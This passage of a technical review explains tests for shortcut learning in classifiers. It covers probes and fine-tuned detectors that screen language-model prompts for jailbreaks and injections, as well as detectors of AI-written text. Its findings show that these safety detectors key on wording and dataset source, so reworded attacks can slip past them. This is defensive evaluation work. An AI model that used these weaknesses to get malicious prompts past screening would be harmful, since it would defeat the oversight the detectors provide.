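A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular cue can compare its accuracy on examples where the cue suggests the right label with its accuracy on examples where the cue suggests the wrong one. This is a more direct test than comparing sources. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) applied this idea to decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. Human annotators marked the case descriptions that revealed the outcome, and the researchers compared accuracy on these "leaky" cases with accuracy on clean ones.

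A gap between groups supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it, since the groups can differ in difficulty. For example, cases whose descriptions reveal the outcome might also be simpler. To check this, researchers can train a model without the cue. If it shows the same gap, difficulty is the more likely explanation. They can also match the examples on other properties, as they do with the typicality of wording in tests of AI-text detectors.

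Group accuracy is also unreliable when groups are small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used datasets whose minority groups mostly had only two validation examples each. Average accuracy over the groups greatly overestimated test performance and sometimes led to the wrong choice of training settings. A classifier that guesses at random between two classes gets both examples right a quarter of the time. If ten such classifiers guess independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right, so a search over many settings can easily select one that did well by chance.

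Results on one benchmark may also fail to carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of published methods. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, were negatively correlated. The spread of scores was similar on those two benchmarks, at 6.2 and 5.8 points, so a ceiling on one of them doesn't explain the negative correlation.

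### Baselines that see only surface cues

A classifier that uses only surface cues can show how much of a task those cues are enough to solve. For text, it might count only single words and short word sequences (n-grams). If it scores nearly as well as a large network, high accuracy on that dataset is not evidence of deeper understanding.

A baseline that sees only $s$ scores 95% in domain A whether the main classifier follows $s$ or $c$, so its score describes the dataset and doesn't show which cue the classifier uses. Surface cues can also be legitimate. A word such as "excellent" expresses a positive opinion in a film review, so a word-counting classifier should do well at sentiment. The baseline is evidence of a possible shortcut only when its cues are unrelated to the intended task or stop working in other domains.

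### Changing the cue or changing the label

Counterfactual edits alter the input to change either the suspected cue or the correct label while keeping the other fixed. The prediction should change only when the correct label does.

The best predictor for domain A, which weights $c$ by 1.73 and $s$ by 2.94, shows why probabilities matter as well as decisions. Start with an example where both cues point to $+1$:

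| Edit | Probability of $+1$ | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 99.1% | $+1$ |
| Reverse $s$ only | 23.0% | $-1$ |
| Reverse $c$ only | 77.0% | $+1$ |

Reversing $s$ changes the decision even though the core cue is intact. Reversing $c$ lowers the probability without changing the decision, so the classifier does give $c$ some weight.

Removing a cue is less informative than reversing it. The same predictor scores 85% using $c$ when $s$ is removed, and 95% using $s$ when $c$ is removed. These scores show that both cues work alone, but not that the predictor follows $s$ whenever they conflict. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) applies a removal test to images of clothing with planted shortcuts. One version keeps the garment on a plain average background. Another keeps only the shortcut, such as a coloured patch, and fills the garment's region so that its outline can't reveal the class.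 High accuracy on the shortcut-only images shows that a network can use the shortcut, but images with conflicting cues are needed to show which cue determines its predictions.

Every edit risks changing more than the intended feature. An awkwardly rewritten sentence or an unnatural-looking filled image region may alter the prediction because it is unlike the training data. An edit may also accidentally change the correct label. If several edits with different side effects change the prediction in the same way, those side effects are a less likely explanation.

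### A worked case: probes for malicious prompts

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these tests to study probes that detect malicious prompts from the representations of frozen language models. Each probe was a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier, that used the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt. It was trained on at most 500 prompts from each of two datasets, one malicious and one harmless.

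On held-out prompts from the training datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. For the out-of-distribution test, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, and one of two malicious datasets. Across seven language models, accuracy was between 0% and 43% on two unseen malicious datasets, but between 79% and 95% on Dolly, an unseen harmless one. Most of the errors were therefore malicious prompts classified as harmless. The probes hadn't learned a general test for harmful content that worked at the same threshold everywhere, but this doesn't show that they used a shortcut. They might have learned only the kinds of harm in their training data, or still ranked malicious prompts above harmless ones and needed only a new threshold.

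Next, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each n-gram as though the n-grams were independent. The classifiers' in-distribution accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, with most scores above 95%. So the probes' high scores didn't require anything beyond surface wording. But the words may themselves express the harm, as "bomb" often does, so the probes may still have learned something about harmfulness.

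The third step separated harm from wording. GPT-4o rewrote the malicious prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label was now harmless, but the probes' accuracy on these rewrites was only 8% to 37%. They flagged most of the rewrites although the harmful content was gone. Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their instructional wording, and accuracy recovered:

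| Language model | Malicious dataset | Original data | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

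The results on the rewrites rule out that the probes flag a prompt only when its content is harmful. They also make a simple loss of sensitivity unlikely, because the errors on the rewrites are false alarms, while the errors on unseen datasets were mostly misses. Reliance on wording explains both kinds of error. The probes flag prompts worded like the malicious training set, even when they are harmless, and miss harmful prompts that are worded differently. The results on the paraphrases rule out that the probes flag anything GPT-4o has written.

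These results don't rule out that the probes might be reacting to strange text. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to use similar-sounding replacements, including "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some rewrites are odd, and paraphrasing could have removed that oddness along with the instructional pattern. They also didn't paraphrase the harmful prompts. If the probes depend on wording, they should miss many harmful prompts after paraphrasing. Their misses on unseen malicious datasets suggest that they would, but those datasets differ in topic as well as wording.

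In a separate test, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words. Many of these questions are also phrased as requests for instructions, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of trigger words from that of sentence patterns.

Further comparisons excluded some technical explanations:

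- **The layer:** probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on unseen attacks, with accuracies between 23% and 46%.
- **The classifier:** logistic regression and a small neural network also scored only about 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites.
- **Safety training:** models with and without instruction tuning gave similar results, between 33% and 47% on unseen attacks.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, and the models were at least 96.5% accurate on two malicious and two harmless datasets. The models therefore probably have the necessary knowledge, and the labels are probably clear enough to learn. But the vector available to the probe may still not contain the answer, because the model performs a different computation when asked directly.

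Wang and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that probes trained on one malicious and one harmless source learn superficial patterns. They conclude more broadly that this is inherent to probing, but they varied the model, layer and classifier while keeping the training data narrow. Narrow data alone could explain why the probes learned superficial patterns.

### Causal verification in text classifiers

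Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for shortcuts and then test whether a classifier uses them. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps patterns associated with a label, provided that the association recurs in a separate part of the data.
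3. A screening step looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong. A pattern passes if the classifier still predicts that label unusually often.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of texts. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label is unchanged. The average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label then measures the pattern's effect.

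On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns. BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, used six. Both were trained on the same data, so inspecting the data alone could not have revealed this difference. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It raised the odds of its associated label tenfold, but neither network met the criteria for using it.

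Audio classifiers also don't always seem to use an available cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained some models on recordings with planted background sounds and others on recordings without them, then tested every model on both kinds. Models for four of the target sounds benefited from the planted background, such as wind behind birdsong. The model for barking dogs showed no sign of having learned the clock sound that accompanied the barking.

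As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on sentiment classification. It found words with strong statistical associations, but none of the 13 patterns with enough examples passed the causal test. This result fits the view that sentiment words express the label itself. A good classifier should barely change its prediction when an edit swaps one positive word for another and keeps the opinion positive. The control used one architecture and one random seed.

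The quality of the edits limits the precision of the method. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. In the worst case, the other six could shift the average probability by six points, twice the three-point threshold for counting a pattern as used. Large effects are therefore more convincing than effects just above the threshold. One edit often removes several patterns, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured effect as an upper bound on each pattern's effect. The method also can't find shortcuts that no short program can express, such as a general writing style.

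### Attribution and ablation

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. They can point to cues nobody suspected, but they are weaker evidence than editing the input. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, review evidence that gradient-based explanations are only weakly faithful to the model's computation. They also note that saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, may fail basic sanity checks or change after tiny changes to the image.

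A planted cue can be used to check an attribution method. *ICON decomposition* (2026) added the outline of a microscope lens to skin images at controlled rates. A network trained on these images relied on the lens as a sign of melanoma, and relied on it more at higher rates. ICON's importance score clearly separated an affected network from a clean one, while three other methods showed only subtle and inconsistent differences. The researchers also added timestamps to the audit images that contained the lens, although no training image had a timestamp. A method that detects correlation rather than use would give the timestamp a high score, but ICON gave near-zero scores to cues the network had never learned.

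A linear classifier's coefficients show directly how much weight each feature has. The study of tribunal decisions examined 5,000 three-word phrases and identified 200 that gave away the outcome, such as "sought to amend". Comparing the weights of these phrases with those of the rest can show whether the leaks dominate the classifier's predictions. Fomin's work on malicious prompts also checks whether features keep their coefficients when one dataset is left out of training.

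Ablation removes the suspected features and measures the loss of accuracy. Removing them from a trained classifier tests that classifier's reliance on them, while retraining without them tests whether the remaining features can replace them. If domain A contained an exact copy of $s$, a classifier retrained without $s$ would still reach 95% accuracy by using the copy, which could wrongly suggest that the original classifier did not rely on $s$. A large loss is also ambiguous if the suspected features include legitimate ones, so the developer should compare it with the loss from removing other features of similar weight.

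### Encoded information and used information

A probe may recover the domain from a representation even when the classifier's decisions don't depend on the domain. For example, refitting the final layer on balanced data from A stops the classifier's decisions from depending on $s$, but a probe can still recover $s$. Similarly, the frozen network that Galstyan and colleagues tested on tissue slides clearly encoded the hospital but still worked well at a new one.

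Some tools for detecting shortcuts measure only what a representation encodes. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) define a shortcut signal as dependence between a representation and a sensitive attribute that remains after accounting for the label. By this definition, the representation with both cues has a shortcut signal even when the final layer ignores $s$. When they compared detection methods on artificial data with no planted effect, three of the methods reported a shortcut every time. Requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree eliminated these false alarms. Agreement strengthens the evidence that the information is present, but it can't show that a classifier uses it.

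An intervention inside the network gets closer to use. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, run a classifier on an image and on a matched image without the cue. At one layer, they replace the values at the cue's location with those from the matched image, then let the computation continue. With $z$ for the raw score of the originally predicted class, they measure

$$W=\frac{z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{replaced}}}{z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{cue removed}}}$$

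If the score is 5 with the cue, 2 without it and 2.3 after the replacement, then $W$ is 0.9, so the replacement removed 90% of the cue's effect. Wang and Lu found that the cue's influence often spreads to other locations in later layers, where the same replacement has little effect. A low $W$ in a later layer doesn't mean that the network ignores the cue, because the cue's influence may have already spread elsewhere.

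### Varying how strongly an attribute is encoded

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, adapted gradient reversal into a test for shortcut learning. They trained a network to detect a disease from X-rays and gave it a second output that predicted the patient's age. They multiplied the age output's gradient by a chosen number before it reached the shared features. Positive numbers strengthened the encoding of age, negative numbers weakened it, and zero gave an ordinary disease classifier. They trained 125 networks, using 25 values of the multiplier and five random seeds for each.

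Researchers froze each network's features and fitted a new linear predictor of age to them. A smaller average error meant that the features encoded age more strongly. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the average error was 11.9 years for the ordinary networks, 13.6 for always guessing the average age, and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age.

Brown and colleagues then measured how much the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age. If this unfairness grows as the network encodes age more strongly, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. Because age can be medically relevant, they call an attribute's effect a shortcut only if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance. In the table, a negative correlation means that networks with a smaller error in predicting age were less fair.

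| Condition and training data | Difference in average age between classes | Correlation of age error with unfairness | $p$-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | $-0.224$ | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age difference increased | 11.2 years | $-0.668$ | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | About 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | $-0.177$ | 0.075 |

When Brown and colleagues changed the link between age and disease across the three effusion datasets, the correlation changed as expected, which is strong evidence that the method responds to the shortcut. Encoding alone was a poor guide to shortcut reliance. Among networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and 47% after training with the larger age difference.

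Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't explain the uneven performance on acne, although the networks encoded age strongly. The evidence for this is less clear, because the correlation for acne is close to the one for the original effusion data, which they treat as evidence of a shortcut. Only the effusion result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and a non-significant result can mean that the test lacked the power to find a small effect.

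The method also found a race-based shortcut in a classifier for enlarged hearts. Unfairness correlated with the encoding of race (correlation 0.469), and some networks were fairer than the original without performing worse.

Shortcut testing requires labels for the attribute, enough examples to measure fairness reliably, and gradient scaling that produces a wide range of encoding strengths. The test shows whether reliance is statistically detectable but doesn't measure how large it is. Negative scaling, like any adversarial training, may remove other useful features along with the attribute, so a change in performance or fairness might not come from the attribute alone.

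### What each test supports

| Test and result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops on a held-out source | The classifier is fragile | Whether the cause is a shortcut, harder inputs, label shift or a poor threshold |
| Accuracy stays high on a held-out source | The classifier works on that source | Whether the source shares the shortcut |
| A surface-only baseline does nearly as well | The dataset can be solved with surface cues | Whether the main classifier uses them, and whether they are legitimate |
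| Accuracy is lower where the cue conflicts with the label | The classifier may rely on the cue | Whether those examples are harder for another reason |
| Changing the cue but not the label changes the prediction | The classifier responds to the edit | Whether the edit also changed something else |
| Changing the label but not the cue leaves the prediction unchanged | The classifier gives the core feature too little weight | Which other cue it follows, if the edit kept several |
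| Attribution highlights the cue | The cue deserves a direct test | Whether the explanation is faithful to the model |
| Removing the cue lowers accuracy | The classifier used what was removed | Whether legitimate information went with it |
| A probe recovers the domain or attribute | The representation encodes it | Whether the decision uses it |
| Unfairness or error grows as the encoding gets stronger | The decision probably depends on the attribute | How large the effect is, and whether other features changed too |

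## Detectors of malicious prompts

Services built on language models often screen incoming prompts with a classifier. Public training data is spread across many datasets, each with its own format, and many contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Fomin combined 18 of these datasets, about 105,000 prompts in total, and measured how well a detector works on a dataset left out of its training.

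### The experiment

Malicious prompts make up 47% of the total and fall into four categories: direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks that try to get around a model's safety training, injections hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract secret information. The harmless prompts include office emails and ordinary instructions. Fomin merged two datasets with the same format, which left 17 datasets for testing. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and six contain both.

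The main detectors were linear probes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was a logistic regression on the frozen model's 4,096 final-layer activations at the end of the user's message. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn, so nearly every test prompt has similar prompts in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation trains 17 probes, each with a different dataset left out.

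| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The AUROCs for the smallest model imply a gap of about 16.9 points, not 16.5.) A conventional test set would not have revealed the problem, since the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the official test splits of six of the datasets.

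The LODO figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in scale between probes.

Accuracy on single datasets avoids that problem, though it depends on the threshold, which is 0.5 here. The next table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on the six official test splits with its accuracy on the same datasets under LODO. The two columns use different prompts from each dataset.

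| Dataset | Malicious share | Dataset in training | LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, hijacked instructions) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (overridden instructions) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
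| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Across the 17 datasets, LODO accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Accuracy also depended on the language model. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none, despite its near-perfect cross-validation score.

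### How much the dataset alone gives away

Single-class datasets, in which any mark of the source gives away the label, supply 61% of Fomin's prompts.

Consider a detector that relies on this shortcut alone, scoring each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset. By a rough calculation from the published counts, it would classify about 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than that of any of the probes under LODO. It would have no basis for scoring prompts from a new dataset.

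The Llama activations used by the probes contain most of this information. Fomin trained a logistic regression to identify the dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The malicious-prompt detector does not necessarily use this information.

Such a shortcut may explain why the probe flagged 17% of Enron's harmless emails when Enron was left out of the training data. Most of the remaining emails probably came from the injection datasets, where nearly every email is an attack, so the probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks. Fomin did not test this explanation by editing the emails.

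Single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap. The average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets, excluding one that is 95% malicious. Jayavibhav had the largest gap in the table, yet half its prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset barely helps to classify them. The probe may have learned patterns specific to that dataset's attacks, or the dataset's labels may follow a different definition of malicious from the others.

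Fomin also held out whole categories. Average accuracy on the two datasets of direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% under LODO to 44.6% when both were missing from training, so training on each had helped the probe classify the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the average fell by only about one point. Training on one dataset in those categories had apparently helped little with the others, although the average combines larger gains and losses.

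### Coefficient retention

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find out which features depend on particular datasets. This network rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For Llama, the list has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active per token on average. Researchers can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

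A linear classifier gives each feature $j$ a coefficient $w_j$. Let $w_j^{(-i)}$ be the coefficient after retraining without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is its worst ratio over all the datasets:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Take two features that both have a coefficient of 2.0 when the classifier trains on datasets A, B and C:

| Dataset left out | First feature: coefficient | First feature: ratio | Second feature: coefficient | Second feature: ratio |
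|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| B | 2.1 | 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.7 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The first feature has a retention of 0.85, and the second has 0.20 because most of its weight depended on B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) are shortcuts for Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) are shortcuts for Gemma.

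These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. It also rises from 25% among the top 20 features to 43% among the top 200. The measure is more useful for comparing features than for estimating how many shortcuts there are.

Measuring retention can reveal dependence that comparing classes would miss. Six of Llama's 14 marked features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they looked like good signs of an attack. But one of the six kept only 3% of its coefficient when Jayavibhav was left out.

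However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut in the sense used here. Nearly all the password-extraction attacks come from Mosscap, so even a feature that correctly recognised attempts to extract a password would lose most of its support without that dataset. Mosscap accounts for six of the marked features. The measure can also miss a real shortcut. If two datasets of attacks share a format, the classifier can still learn it from one when the other is left out.

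Removing the marked features from the Llama classifier hardly changed its performance. Average AUROC on the mixed datasets under LODO fell from 0.867 to 0.866, though scores on individual datasets moved more, rising 2.8 points on one and falling 2.4 on another. Fomin concludes that other features carry much the same information, and does not claim that the marked features cause the gap.

### Seven attempted repairs

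Fomin tried six repairs on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Repair | Change in overall LODO accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|
| DANN, with an adversary that predicts the dataset | +0.4 |
| Projecting out 16 directions that predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of that weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
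| Setting the 22 marked features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These are changes in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted directly from the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, but all of them are small. They are also averages, and the effect on individual datasets was sometimes large. DANN raised accuracy by 13 points on one dataset of indirect injections and lowered it by 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no DANN settings that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results across random seeds, but did not search exhaustively and does not rule them out.

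Class frequencies limit alignment most severely on this benchmark. Under perfect alignment, the detector's miss rate on an entirely malicious dataset and its false-positive rate on an entirely harmless one would always sum to 1, making the detector useless. Only partial alignment can help, but the adversary cannot distinguish the dataset information that should be kept from the rest.

Reweighting can't correct the single-class datasets, because they contain no examples that contradict the shortcut.

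### Projection and its random control

Subspace projection is a more direct way to remove dataset information. Fomin trained a linear classifier to predict the dataset and extracted the 16 main directions from its weights. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the projection replaces every activation vector $h$ with

$$h'=h-UU^\top h$$

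and a new detector then trains on $h'$. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points overall. It rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections and fell by 34.4 on the injections in tool outputs.

To test whether removing any 16 directions would reduce accuracy, Fomin removed 16 random directions instead and repeated this ten times. Accuracy changed by −0.02 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the number of directions does not explain the loss. The amount of variation removed could still explain it, because a network's activations vary far more along some directions than others, and 16 random directions may contain much less of the total variation than the 16 that predict the dataset. Random directions with matching variance would have been a stricter comparison.

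The 16 removed directions contain 9.2% of the squared length of the detector's weight vector, while random directions contain 0.4%, matching the expected share of 16/4,096. The directions that identify datasets therefore overlap with those that identify attacks more than chance would produce, although about 90% of the weight vector's squared length lies outside the removed space.

Fomin treats this as evidence of partial overlap, not as proof that the two kinds of information are causally entangled. Even an ideal detector would show some overlap here, because five of the datasets are entirely harmless and the other six entirely malicious, so knowing a prompt's class narrows down which dataset it came from. A direction that truly measured malice would therefore help to predict the dataset, and the projection could remove it. The result may reflect how the benchmark combines classes and sources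 more than how the language model organises its activations.

### Fine-tuned classifiers on unseen sources

Fomin's detectors are mostly probes on frozen activations. Fine-tuning a whole network could produce better features or stronger shortcuts. Other results from 2025 and 2026 show that fine-tuned classifiers also lose much of their performance on unseen sources.

A detector's score on "unseen" jailbreaks depends heavily on how researchers define "unseen". Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on the missing type. AUROC was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all five types they tried. But the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so BERT could still use any features specific to those collections. Many of the type labels also came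 from a classifier that was just over 80% accurate, so some examples of the "missing" type may have remained in training.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* used new sources instead. It reports results for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, fine-tuned on prompts from three datasets and tested on three other combinations of sources. The last two columns give the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

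| Test data | RoBERTa AUROC | DeBERTa AUROC | RoBERTa, attacks caught | DeBERTa, attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training sources | 0.982 | 0.986 | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.868 | 0.854 | 43.6% | 33.7% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with similar wording | 0.834 | 0.878 | 11.1% | 35.2% |
| A separate injection benchmark | 0.840 | 0.815 | 10.0% | 9.8% |

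The drop in AUROC is at least as large as in Fomin's Llama experiment. However, the training set had only 694 prompts, so the drop may be due to too few attacks in the training data. The in-distribution test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so its 1% figures are imprecise. On the second new combination, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.923, higher than either network's.

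More training data does not by itself prevent false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and DeBERTa on 27,093 prompts. On held-out data, both models had F1 scores above 0.98 and wrongly flagged less than 3% of harmless prompts. But DistilBERT flagged 46.1%, and DeBERTa 31.4%, of 872 harmless prompts that came from public collections and mentioned subjects such as security or system prompts. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rates don't estimate false alarms in ordinary use.

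Whether a prompt's source appeared in the training data seems to explain part of this. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of prompts from a collection absent from its training data, compared with 18.3% and 4.7% for two collections that were included in paraphrased form. Phrasing a prompt as an instruction, such as a request to play a role, had a stronger effect, but the source still had an effect after Shire and Kim controlled for phrasing.

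Adding 419 specially written harmless prompts to the training data reduced DeBERTa's false-positive rate on new prompts written under similar guidelines from 48.1% to 0.1%, but its rate on the public collections stayed at 31%. The added examples corrected errors only on prompts that resembled them. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of the difficult public prompts.

Experiments that remove words give more direct evidence of a shortcut. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. ProtectAI's fine-tuned detector flagged 53.9% of them, but only 23.8% after the researchers removed those words. For PromptGuard 2, the detector described in *LlamaFirewall*, the rate fell from 11.5% to 1.7%. The rate for Deepset's detector barely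 changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%. That detector also flagged 65.9% of ordinary harmless prompts, so its false positives are not limited to prompts containing those words.

Even a detector that still ranks prompts well on a new source needs a threshold suited to that source. In Fomin's LODO tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that detectors would flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. At its threshold, a linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to 5%, but some detectors then missed most attacks of a particular kind despite a high AUROC for it.

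## Detectors of AI-written text

Fomin's detectors did worse on new datasets, perhaps because some of what they had learned was specific to their training data. Detectors of AI-written text have an additional problem, because the cue that works best on text from new generators also leads them to flag formal human writing as AI-written.

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, calls this cue typicality. Roughly, a text is typical if a language model finds it predictable. The usual measure of predictability is the average negative log-likelihood of its $T$ words,

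$$\mathrm{NLL}(x)=-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to each word after reading the ones before it. A low value means that the text is predictable. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their output often has a lower value than human writing. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, reached an AUROC of about 0.91 by treating predictable text as AI-written, without training a classifier.

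### A direction the pretrained network already had

Smirnov looked for typicality inside networks that nobody had yet fine-tuned as detectors. The reference texts came from HC3, a collection that pairs people's answers to questions with ChatGPT's answers from early 2023. Let $\bar h_{\text{AI}}$ be the average representation of AI-written texts and $\bar h_{\text{human}}$ the average for HC3's human answers. The typicality of a text is its position along the line from the second average to the first:

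$$\tau(x)=h(x)\cdot d,\qquad d=\frac{\bar h_{\text{AI}}-\bar h_{\text{human}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{AI}}-\bar h_{\text{human}}\rVert}$$

In all fifteen networks tested, texts further along this line tended to be more predictable to Llama 3 8B. The correlation between $\tau$ and the negative log-likelihood ranged from $-0.24$ to $-0.82$.

The next table compares two kinds of human writing with HC3's informal human answers. An AUROC above 0.5 means the writing looks more like AI text than the informal answers do.

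| Network | News articles, before fine-tuning | News articles, after fine-tuning | Essays by learners of English, before fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ELECTRA | 0.806 | 0.889 | 0.090 |
| RoBERTa | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.204 |
| DeBERTa | 0.834 | 0.967 | 0.064 |

The pretrained networks already placed *New York Times* articles towards the AI end of the line and learners' essays towards the other end. Fine-tuning strengthened the effect for the *Times* articles in two networks and slightly weakened it in RoBERTa. Smirnov needed labelled examples of both classes to find the direction of the line, so the pretrained networks contained a property that could easily be made into a detector, but only with labels.

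A logistic regression on frozen representations, trained on only 24 labeled texts, performed about as well as full fine-tuning. Its AUROC averaged 0.900 across four networks and six test collections, compared with 0.895 for full fine-tuning.

### The inherited part and the residual

To find out what fine-tuning had added, Smirnov split the fine-tuned detector's raw score $z(x)$ into two parts. A linear regression predicts the score from the representation $h_0(x)$ that the network computed before fine-tuning:

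$$z(x)=\underbrace{\alpha+\beta\cdot h_0(x)}_{\text{inherited}}+\underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{residual}}$$

On text from generators absent from training, the inherited part had an AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.86, and the residual only 0.55 to 0.60. But on the training generators, the residual reached 0.82 in ELECTRA, 0.63 in RoBERTa and 0.86 in DeBERTa. Fine-tuning therefore added useful information about AI text, though most of it applied only to the training generators. The residual could also identify which of eleven generators had written a text, at 2.6 to 3.0 times the chance rate.

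The same split gave similar results in two other settings. For a Chinese detector, the AUROC on a new generator was 0.825 for the inherited part and 0.648 for the residual. For Python code, the figures were 0.994 and 0.73. The complete Chinese detector scored 0.869, so fine-tuning still helped transfer somewhat.

A linear regression can miss inherited information that fine-tuning has combined nonlinearly, and so count it as residual. Smirnov argues that this would make the residual transfer better, so its poor transfer is not an artefact of the method. But the inherited part includes everything the regression can predict from the old representation, and typicality is only one direction in it. The split therefore shows that most of the transferable signal came from pretraining, but it does not show that this signal is typicality.

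### Formal writers bear the cost

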